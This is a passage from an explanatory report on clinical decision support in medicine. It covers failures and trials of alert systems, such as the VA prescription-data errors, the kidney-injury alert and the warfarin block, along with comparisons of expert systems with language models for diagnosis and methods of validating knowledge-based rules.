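A much larger failure affected the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which was moving its hospitals from an old record system to a new one. Patients could visit hospitals on either system, so a shared database passed on their drugs and allergies. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2024) told Congress that a coding error had sent the wrong identifiers for certain mail-order prescriptions since October 2020. When a physician at a hospital on the old system ordered a drug, the software could check it against the wrong drug instead of the one the patient was taking.

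Staff noticed an incorrect check in March 2023, and the supplier corrected new prescriptions within about a week, but the wrong identifiers already in the database remained. The investigation uncovered other errors, such as missing allergies and discontinued drugs still listed as current. The VA could not tell which patients these errors affected, so it classed everyone with a prescription or allergy from the new system, about 250,000 people, as at risk. Earlier tests had checked whether the new system sent the data, but nobody had verified that the data were accurate when users of the old system retrieved them.

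One patient needed the steroid prednisone to replace hormones that their adrenal glands underproduced. The current prescription did not appear in the old system, so staff at a residential programme did not order the drug. On the fifth day the patient began to behave unusually and later had to go to an emergency department. The missing data misled a pharmacist and a nurse practitioner rather than an automated rule, but an automatic check relying on the same data would also have missed the prescription.

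The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* lists its recommendation to correct the stored data as completed in February 2025. It lists its recommendation to review whether patients were harmed as completed in May 2025, more than two years after the problem was discovered.

### The kidney-injury alert

In these cases the software did something its designers had not intended. An alert that works as designed may also do harm. The most worrying evidence for this comes from a trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System.

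Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms at first, and physicians often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule that flagged patients whose creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. The trial randomly assigned 6,030 flagged patients to two groups. For half of them, a pop-up alerted clinicians to the injury and offered a set of tests. For the rest, the system recorded the alert without displaying it.

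Overall the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or got worse. But the results differed between hospitals:

| | Patients | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

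In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died with alerts and 33 without. How far should anyone trust this?

There are good reasons to take the higher death rate with alerts at these two hospitals seriously. The trial assigned alerts at random, and the researchers had planned to test whether the effect varied by hospital before alerts began at either one. The 8.6% death rate without alerts matches the hospitals' rate for such patients two years earlier, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. The relative risk of death with alerts was 1.82, and still 1.58 after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

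However, the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and some of these splits will show striking differences by chance. It is fairer to test whether the alert's effect on deaths varied among all six hospitals by more than chance would explain, and that result was borderline (P = 0.05). Deaths were also somewhat lower with alerts in the teaching hospitals. Few people would conclude from this evidence that the alert saved lives there, which is a reason to doubt that it killed patients in the non-teaching hospitals.

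The researchers also could not find a mechanism. They suspected that clinicians had responded by giving too much intravenous fluid, but the data did not support this. Drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths either. Several small effects could still have added up to cause harm, but the lack of a mechanism makes chance more plausible. Wilson and colleagues say that the finding should only generate hypotheses, yet they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which goes further than their evidence. The result does not establish that the alert caused any deaths, but it justifies monitoring deaths closely wherever a hospital introduces such an alert.

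Later studies have not found higher mortality, though they do not settle what happened in those two hospitals. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested an alert with general treatment advice on 2,208 patients at a Chinese teaching hospital. Clinicians responded to the alerts, giving new intravenous fluids to 82.6% of patients with alerts and 61.8% of those without, but kidney outcomes were no better. In the hospital, 19.9% of patients with alerts died, compared with 17.7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

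A second Yale trial, with over 5,000 patients, sent alerts only for those taking a drug that could worsen their acute kidney injury. According to Zoler's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, clinicians stopped more of these drugs "without endangering patients". Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but this result calls for the same caution as the deaths in the first trial.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The risk of death with alerts was 0.96 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients with alerts were less likely to get worse but more likely to have dialysis (about 68 per thousand, compared with 59 without alerts). Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the dialysis figure as very low. Physicians may have recognised the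 need for dialysis sooner, or they may have treated too readily.

### Why most alerts are false

As with the search for new drug uses, even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms if the event it warns about is rare. Suppose that a drug reaction will affect 1 in 200 patients. An alert has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it triggers for 90% of the patients who will have the reaction, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who won't. Among 2,000 patients:

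| | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Will have the reaction | 10 | 9 |
| Will not have it | 1,990 | 199 |

$$\frac{9}{9 + 199} \approx 4.3\%$$

About 4% of alerts are true. Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 4.8%, because nearly all the false alerts come from the large group of patients who would not react. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to about 20 and make 31% of alerts true.

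Alert fatigue can lead a clinician who sees 23 alerts for each useful one to dismiss alerts out of habit, including the useful one. But dismissal is often correct. In the example, clinicians who judged every case perfectly would still override 96% of the alerts. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, makes the same point and notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

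### How often clinicians override alerts

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites older research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

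More specific alerts tend to do better. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about unsuitable prescriptions of two blood thinners, mostly doses that were too low. Prescribers changed the prescription in 34% of 243 encounters. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. Nearly all of these overrides, 845 of 882, were for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before. For the other patients, clinicians overrode only about 4% of alerts. If a patient had already taken the drug without trouble, the clinician may have trusted that experience over a genetic prediction.

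The reasons clinicians give also suggest that many overrides are sensible. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time, and in 88% of those overrides they said they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are reasonable first steps, provided the clinicians followed through.

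In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists considered 56.0% of critical alerts and 75.8% of non-critical ones irrelevant, most often because the software performed poorly. A physician would have been right to override those alerts, but one who dismisses alerts by reflex would also miss the 44% of critical alerts that deserved attention.

### A block on warfarin

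If clinicians ignore too many warnings, a hospital can make the important ones nearly impossible to ignore. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this approach on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either a near-absolute block on ordering the two drugs together or the hospitals' usual practice.

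Clinicians gave up the order for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of 148 ordinary warnings in the other group. This was the trial that Roshanov and colleagues mention, in which four patients had to wait for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months.

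Accounts differ on whether the delays did lasting damage. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, but the study's lead author, Brian Strom, is quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The trial also cannot show whether the block did more harm than good. If clinicians had responded to it as the other group responded to their alerts, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and caused four delays, but nobody knows how many of those 85 orders would have led to a bleed.

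The rule was medically sound for most patients, but it didn't allow for the rare patient for whom the risk of the combination was worth taking. A physician can recognise such cases, which a short rule usually can't cover. Other well-meant limits on treatment may carry a similar risk. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies with mostly favourable results, mentions one in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

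### Relying on the software too much

Clinicians can also trust a system too much. They may follow advice that doesn't suit the patient, or take the absence of a warning as proof that an order is safe. Overtrust is harder to study than overriding, because the record system logs dismissed alerts but not the checks a physician skipped.

Over-reliance makes broken links more dangerous. A physician who has seen allergy warnings work for years has good reason to stop checking the allergy list by hand, but this is safe only while the warnings work. When the VA discovered its errors, it told staff at hospitals with the old system to replace the automatic checks with manual ones for affected patients. Case described the manual checks as complex and time-consuming, and doubted that pharmacists and other staff could sustain the extra vigilance. A hospital can't simply return to its old way of working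 when its rules fail, because its staffing and routines may already depend on the software.

### Are readable rules easier to fix?

The Brigham cases support only part of what supporters of knowledge-based AI often argue, that people can find and correct its errors because they can read the rules. Being able to read the amiodarone rule helped people correct it once someone knew it was failing. The cause was then plain (the rule used the drug's old code, 40), and the repair took a day. A learned model trained on the old code might also have failed when the code changed, but it would have had no line containing the code for someone to correct.

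The rule's readability did not help reveal the fault. Anyone who read the rule during those three years could have found it medically correct, since the number 40 looks wrong only to someone who knows about the change. The aspirin rule was correct throughout, and the teams took several weeks to trace its false alerts to the outside service. Of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 study, 37 came from new codes and values, software defects, moves between systems, or outside services, and reading the rule would rarely have been enough to explain them.

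It also helps to have a record of how a rule has changed. The Brigham's staff were supposed to record every edit by hand, but their log had no entry for the changes to the lead rule. There was also an automatic log, but a software fault had made it unreliable. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Correcting one rule can also break another. In one of the 68 cases, an analyst changed a shared definition of heart disease to fix one rule and broke another that used it. Such damage can be traced because software can list every rule that depends on a definition, whereas no such list exists for a retrained model.

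The most useful way to detect failures is for a hospital to count how often each alert appears and investigate sudden changes, which is how people found 17 of the 68 malfunctions. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison in which six statistical methods all detected known malfunctions in four decision support systems. Counting alerts doesn't require readable rules, so it would also work for a learned model. Clinicians' comments can also reveal failures. In one hospital, clinicians kept overriding a suggestion to give insulin with remarks such as "Patient already received insulin", and a researcher who read the remarks found that the rule was overlooking some earlier doses.

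## How do expert systems compare with language models, and does combining them help?

Like expert systems, language models can suggest diagnoses, and they can read a patient's notes without anyone converting them first. In tests with language models from 2024, expert systems did clearly better on rare diseases. They also did better in general medicine, but that difference could be due to chance. Newer language models have closed much of the gap. Systems that combine the two usually do better than a language model alone, though nearly all the evidence comes from the systems' developers.

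### DXplain and 36 unpublished cases

According to Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, Massachusetts General Hospital first developed DXplain in 1984. Its knowledge base now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, such as symptoms and test results. The profiles record how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease. A user picks the patient's findings from DXplain's own vocabulary, and the program ranks the diseases that could explain them. If the findings support many diseases equally weakly, it ranks common diseases above rare ones. Clicking a diagnosis shows which findings support it and which others would strengthen it.

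*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with the versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 available in March 2024. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain. They used 36 difficult cases from real patients. As far as they could tell, none of the cases had been published, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data.

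DXplain cannot process a written case description, so three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into DXplain's vocabulary. The language models received the original text. Each system listed 25 diagnoses per case, and Feldman and colleagues counted a case as a success if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list.

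| | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 (72%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 of 36 (39%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

DXplain's lead over ChatGPT in the first row is three cases, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The P values are 0.36 against ChatGPT and 0.19 against Gemini with laboratory results, and 0.09 and 0.08 without them. Counting every version of the test, DXplain found seven diagnoses that ChatGPT missed, and ChatGPT found four that DXplain missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 55% of the time. The word "Outperform" in the hospital group's headline is therefore an overstatement.

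How the researchers prompted the language models may also have affected the results. Feldman and colleagues mention that another researcher, Rutledge, gave ChatGPT-4 the same cases and found the right diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61% of the time. In their own test, it was among the first five only 36% of the time. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so asking for 25 diagnoses may have made the ranking worse. Both language models have since been superseded.

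Some of DXplain's misses had causes that an editor could correct. Its profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins, lacked one of the proteins found in the patient. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, DXplain weighed the pain's three-week duration too heavily against the diagnosis.

At least one of the three systems found the diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases. This is a reason to combine them, but a physician with all three lists would have to sort through up to 75 suggestions.

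### Exomiser and 5,213 rare-disease cases

Reese and colleagues, who include developers of Exomiser, ran a much larger test with 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser got each patient's features as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), about 16 per patient. For the language models, a program turned the same record into a short text that listed the terms and the patient's sex and age. Neither Exomiser nor the language models got DNA data.

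Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases. The best of seven language models, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Exomiser ranked the right disease in the top ten in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview. The difference in first-place rankings is about 620 patients, which is too many to be explained by chance.

The format of the test favoured Exomiser, because the language models were given lists of terms and could not use their ability to read a physician's notes. Exomiser may also have benefited because curators build the disease profiles it uses from published cases, and some of the same articles may have supplied the test patients. The language models may have been trained on those articles too, so it is hard to know which benefited more from the overlap.

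Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, measured how much shared sources can affect results. They built a simple program that compares a patient's HPO terms with disease profiles, weighting each match by its information content, and tested it on a later version of the same collection of patients. For the rarest diseases, it ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of cases after they removed profile entries supported only by the patient's own article, and in 5.2% under a stricter control.

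Their study, from August 2026, is also the most recent to include Exomiser and a large modern language model. It gave every system only HPO terms. The table shows how often each ranked the right answer first:

| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 people | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model | 49.5% | 22.4% |
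| Jiang and colleagues' phenotype matcher | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser without DNA data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek did much better than the phenotype matcher for the less rare diseases. For the rarer ones the two were about level, since the three-point gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek's figure slightly overstates its performance, because it gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 patients with rarer diseases, and those 90 were harder cases than average. Exomiser's row is not directly comparable with the others, because it ranks genes while they rank diseases.

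The small model's drop from 39.2% to 4.6% matters to hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers, because models of this size are the easiest for them to run. Eight such models all scored below 5% on the rarer diseases.

The 2024 result therefore no longer shows that language models in general are worse than phenotype matching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not the strongest model of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest ones against Exomiser. These comparisons all concern diagnosis from features alone. Hospitals normally also give Exomiser the patient's DNA variants, which greatly improves its accuracy.

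### DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a group of language-model agents with more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date sources of medical knowledge. DeepRare accepts genetic results as well as free text and HPO terms, and links its reasoning to evidence that a physician can look up. *Nature* published the work in February 2026.

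DeepRare's developers compared it with Exomiser on 168 patients who had both clinical and genetic data. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 69.1% of cases (about 116 patients), and Exomiser did so in 55.9% (about 94). With so few patients, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a few percentage points to over 20. The result is also weak evidence of how well language models perform on their own, because DeepRare depends on outside tools and knowledge, some of which people compiled by hand.

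Given only HPO terms, DeepRare averaged 57.2% across several collections of patients, but its scores varied widely. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* that it scored 73% on one public collection and 29% on another, which came from hospital records.

Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies of language models. Systems with help, such as search tools, agents or extra training, ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. In all four papers that tested a model with and without help on the same patients, the model did better with help, by 4.5 to 36 points. But the choice of patients made a bigger difference. The pooled score was 52.0% on a collection called RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, which has more very rare diseases and is the source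 of Reese and colleagues' cases. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as being at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases might have been in the models' training data. None of the studies followed new patients in a clinic.

### Three ways to combine them

Developers have joined language models to explicit knowledge in three main ways:

- **A language model extracts facts for a rule engine.** The model reads the notes and fills in a fixed list of facts, and ordinary rules draw the conclusion.
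- **A knowledge graph or ontology supplies evidence to a language model.** A program looks up relevant diseases, genes or guideline passages, and the model uses them to form its answer.
- **Rules limit what a language model may say.** The rules work out which answers are allowed, and the model chooses among them or explains them. Some systems withhold an answer that fails a check.

A system can use more than one of these approaches. DeepRare mainly supplies evidence to language models, while several of the newer experiments extract information at the start and apply limits at the end.

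### From a patient note to a diagnosis

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first design with a note about a 58-year-old man. For ten days he has had on-and-off chest heaviness, usually after climbing two flights of stairs. It lasts three to five minutes and eases with rest. He is mildly breathless on exertion but has no nausea. He has smoked heavily and has high blood pressure, and both his parents had heart attacks in their fifties. His electrocardiogram shows only non-specific changes, and his troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is normal.

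A language model first turns the note into separate facts. In a second pass, it checks each fact against the text. If the first pass had listed nausea as a symptom, for example, the second should remove it because the man denied having any. The system then exports the facts to Prolog, a programming language for logic. In plain English, the Prolog program looks like this:

```
Facts:   symptom: chest pain
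         trigger: exertion
         risk factor: smoking
         laboratory: normal troponin

Rule 1:  IF   the patient has chest pain
         AND  exertion triggers it
         AND  the patient has a risk factor
         AND  raised troponin is NOT among the facts
         THEN the diagnosis is stable angina

Rule 2:  IF   the patient has chest pain
         AND  raised troponin is among the facts
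         THEN the diagnosis is a heart attack
```

Stable angina is chest pain on exertion caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. To find a diagnosis, Prolog works backwards through the rules, as MYCIN did. Rule 1 succeeds and rule 2 fails, so the diagnosis is stable angina.

Alongside this strict logic, the system gives each symptom a weight between 0 and 1 to distinguish mild breathlessness from severe. With these weights, it scores stable angina at 0.72, chest pain from outside the heart at 0.18 and a heart attack at 0.10. A cardiologist who finds the pain atypical can lower the weight for heaviness. The score for angina then falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test.

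On a public set of symptom descriptions, the complete system named the right disease first in 44.8% of cases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o and 37.4% for the rules without weights or probabilities. The combination beat both of its parts, but the test suits it unusually well because a program generated the patients from rules. GPT-4o is also an old model.

### What the 2026 experiments found

The most informative experiment is on *extraction for a rule engine*. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MedDEx, a system that recommends treatment according to clinical guidelines. A language model reads the record and fills in the facts that the guideline needs. Rules then determine the cancer's stage and select the matching branch of the guideline. Finally, the model writes a treatment plan, which MedDEx limits to the options on that branch.

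Lu and colleagues tested reasoning separately from reading by giving the rules and a small language model the same facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage. Each had to choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied. The rules agreed with the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model agreed in 59.5% when it was given the guideline's criteria, 58.3% when it was asked to reason step by step, and 36.1% when the majority answer from five attempts was used. The gap was widest for cancers that had spread, at 86.8% for the rules and 52.1% for the model's best method.

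The advantage shrinks quickly if the rules are given poor facts. When MedDEx had to extract all the facts from the record itself, its rules chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases. The same rules were right in 24.7% of cases when their input was a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage.

MedDEx's lead varied across two other sets of guidelines. On one, its conclusions matched the guideline in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best rival method. On the other, it led by less than half a point. It needed two model calls per case, compared with about 20 for a team of language-model agents that discuss each case.

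All the language models in these tests were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used two of the strongest models of late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rules, but did not test whether either could follow the guideline unaided. A gap of 20 points for a small model may be much narrower for either of the two stronger models.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested a similar design with eleven language models on three tasks, including deciding whether patients qualify for a clinical trial. The model added facts to an ontology, and a reasoner applied rules that experts had written. Across all tasks and models, this worked significantly better than giving the model a few worked examples and asking for an answer. A further test showed that some of the gain came from the reasoner, not just from asking the model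 for information in a more orderly way.

*Supplying evidence to a language model* helps most when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On the Phenopacket Store, Nguyen and colleagues found that several language models without a knowledge graph ranked the right disease first in about 19% to 24% of cases. RareSeek, a medically trained model with access to a knowledge graph, reached 41.4%. RareSeek differs from the other models in more than the graph, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

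The model can also miss a disease because the search didn't find it. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports that having language models reorder a list of candidate diseases raised the share of correct first answers by 12.6 percentage points. But for 340 patients (30%), the correct disease was not among the 30 candidates, so the models could not rank it first. LIRICAL, another phenotype-matching program, had the disease in its top 30 for 183 of these patients, so a better search would have helped many of them.

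One way around this is to let both methods propose diseases. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) combines a language model with Phenomizer, which ranks diseases by HPO terms. The language model was right in 18.3% of the cases that Phenomizer got wrong. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either system ranked it first, accuracy would be 10.3 percentage points higher than that of the better system alone. Real combinations cannot reach this limit because nobody knows in advance which answer is right.

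*Limiting what a model may say* can make errors rarer at the cost of leaving some questions unanswered. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested this on 1,100 questions that require a medical calculation. A language model extracted the values from the text twice. If the two sets matched, a program did the calculation, and if not, the system gave no answer. The results with a DeepSeek model were:

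| Method | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reference material | all | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Calculation only if both extractions match | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% |
| The same, with the language model answering the rest | all | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The strict version made few mistakes but left a third of the questions unanswered. Sending those to the language model gave the best overall result, but only the calculation program's answers had passed the check. A hospital that used this arrangement would need to show clinicians which answers had been checked.

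### How a valid chain of reasoning can give a wrong answer

Suppose the man with chest pain had a raised troponin level, but the language model misread it as normal. The facts would then include chest pain, exertion and smoking but not raised troponin, so rule 1 would give stable angina. A physician who checked the logic would find no error, but the patient might be having a heart attack. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the facts with the original note.

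Leaving out a fact can do the same harm. Rule 1 requires only that raised troponin is not among the facts, and Prolog treats anything it cannot find as false. If the model left out the troponin result, or if nobody had ordered the test, the program would still conclude that the patient has stable angina. A safer rule would require a normal troponin result.

The rules may also be incomplete. Neither rule takes into account that the pain began only ten days ago, although recent onset can be a sign of unstable angina, which is more dangerous. The trace shows which rules the program applied, but it doesn't show which rules are missing.

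Misreadings are common. With one of its language models, MedDEx correctly identified all three parts of the cancer stage (the tumour itself, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread to other organs) in only 26.9% of English cases. Many of the errors did not affect the choice of treatment scenario, but despite each error, the record of how the rules had run was complete and valid.

Having the model read the text twice catches only some errors, because it may make the same mistake both times. In Li and colleagues' test on questions about legal contracts, DeepSeek's two readings agreed on a wrong answer 252 times. A further check of the facts against the contract removed 63 of these, but also 51 right answers. The other 189 wrong answers passed this check and had valid derivations.

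Plausible explanations from language models raise the same problem. Experts agreed with 95.4% of DeepRare's chains of reasoning, but when it had only HPO terms, its first diagnosis was right in 57.2% of cases on average. If the chains the experts reviewed were typical, many of those they approved must have ended in a wrong diagnosis. This is possible because a chain can cite real evidence for a disease the patient does not have.

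Purely symbolic systems can also vary widely in accuracy, even when their reasoning is open to inspection. In *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping*, Das (2026) tested a program on four sets of patients who might have dengue fever. All of the program's scoring steps can be inspected. It classified 99.6% of patients correctly in one set and 55.8% in another, with an equally complete audit trail in both.

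An audit trail is still useful because it narrows down where an error can be. In the chest pain example, a physician has only four facts and two rules to check. But this saves time only if checking the facts is quicker than reading the note and making the diagnosis unaided.

### Are hand-built knowledge bases still needed?

Some researchers expect stronger language models to make many of these knowledge-based methods unnecessary. They argue that converting notes into standard terms is slow and loses information, and that a model trained on enough medical text already contains the knowledge that curators write down.

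The strongest evidence for this comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They trained a model called RaDaR to diagnose rare diseases from ordinary clinical notes. It is small enough for a hospital to run itself. At three Chinese hospitals they tested it on the full notes and then on HPO terms alone, counting how often the right disease was in its top five:

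| Hospital | Full notes | HPO terms only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% |

With the full notes, RaDaR also beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 points. Chen and colleagues examined individual cases and found that inaccurate HPO terms and details lost in the conversion partly explained DeepRare's lower scores. RaDaR was trained to work with full notes, which accounts for some of the drop in the table. Even so, the differences are large and consistent, and they suggest that reducing a patient's notes to a list of terms can make diagnosis less accurate.

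RaDaR also helped physicians in a randomised trial. Among the 76 physicians who completed it, those with RaDaR and internet search diagnosed 49.4% of the test cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those with internet search alone. However, physicians with RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. The trial had no group using an expert system, so it does not show whether DXplain or a phenotype matcher would have helped as much.

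General-purpose models are improving too. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standard cases. All of them gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had full information, but they failed more than 80% of the time early in a case, when a physician needs a sensible list of possible diagnoses. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

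RaDaR is weaker evidence against hand-built knowledge than it first appears. It can read a patient's notes without HPO terms, but Chen and colleagues could not have trained it in the same way without the ontology. They generated about two-thirds of its training cases artificially from the HPO and Orphanet, the catalogue of rare diseases. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding such cases raised accuracy by 7.3 points for the diseases with no real training cases. RaDaR's training still left out nearly 2,000 rare diseases because nobody had recorded their features in a usable form.

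Rare diseases also provide few past cases for training a model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a specially trained model, MINT, that ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of cases when its training data included the disease and in 7.0% when it did not. For the diseases MINT had not seen, a system that looked up information did better, at 13.8%. Both figures are low, but adding a newly discovered disease to a database is much quicker than waiting for enough cases to train a model.

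Evidence from ordinary hospital notes is mixed. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) reports that language models did much worse on rare diseases in such notes than earlier studies had suggested. RaDaR may do less well elsewhere, because its hospitals were leading centres and every patient in the test had a confirmed rare disease.

On RareBench, LIRICAL still ranked the right disease first more often than any of the language models that Chen and colleagues tested, including RaDaR. Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR did best on Reese and colleagues' cases, with 48.2%. But Reese and colleagues found the right disease in Exomiser's top three in 46.3% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%, so its top-five rate must lie between those figures. RaDaR's lead may therefore depend on how each team decided what counted as a match.

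In the results so far, language models are better than expert systems at reading notes, and for diagnosis from symptoms the best of them now match or beat programs that only compare lists of features. Hand-built knowledge still helps with the rarest diseases and, at least for small models, with following a guideline exactly. It is not yet known whether the strongest models need that help, but a test like Lu and colleagues' could answer this.

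Some hand-written rules would remain even if a model contained all medical knowledge. A hospital chooses the threshold and time limit for its metformin warning, and no model can learn that choice from the medical literature. Someone has to state it, and an explicit rule is a convenient way to apply it identically to every patient.

Language models may change how people produce this knowledge. Feldman and colleagues have begun using one to extract findings from notes and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary, which took several physicians in their study. They also suggest asking language models to justify diagnoses that DXplain missed, so that its editors can find gaps in the disease profiles. In Lu and colleagues' project, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the guideline rules, which the researchers then tested and reviewed by hand. If this works more widely, it will ease the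 shortage of expert time that has limited expert systems since MYCIN.

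## How is a knowledge-based system validated and regulated?

The amiodarone reminder was medically correct, but it failed for more than three years because a drug code had changed. Patients did no better with the kidney-injury alert, even though it worked as its designers intended. Validating a knowledge-based system therefore requires checking separately whether the rules match the guideline, whether the software runs them correctly on real data, and whether patients benefit.

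Regulators must decide which systems need an outside check before doctors use them. In the United States, this depends largely on whether a clinician can review the reasoning behind a system's advice, while in the European Union it depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision based on that advice could do.

### Methods of validation

No single method answers all three questions:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
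|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The rule matches the guideline | Faults in the code or the data |
| Test cases | The software gives the expected answer for invented patients | Situations nobody thought of |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the model allows | Mistakes in turning the guideline into a model |
| Silent running | How the rule behaves on live data | How clinicians respond |
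| Trial | Effects on care and on patients | Rare harms, and faults that appear later |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes after release | Faults that were there from the first day |

Test cases are most useful near the limits in a rule. The metformin rule has a threshold of 30 and a time limit of three months. A tester might try eGFR values of 29, 30 and 31, each with a result that is recent, just inside the time limit or just outside it. These nine combinations, plus a patient with no result, make ten cases. Repeating them for plain metformin, a combination brand such as Janumet and an unrelated drug gives 30. A clinician should write down the correct answers beforehand, because a programmer who has misread the guideline will repeat the mistake in the tests. Staff can rerun all 30 cases after every software upgrade.

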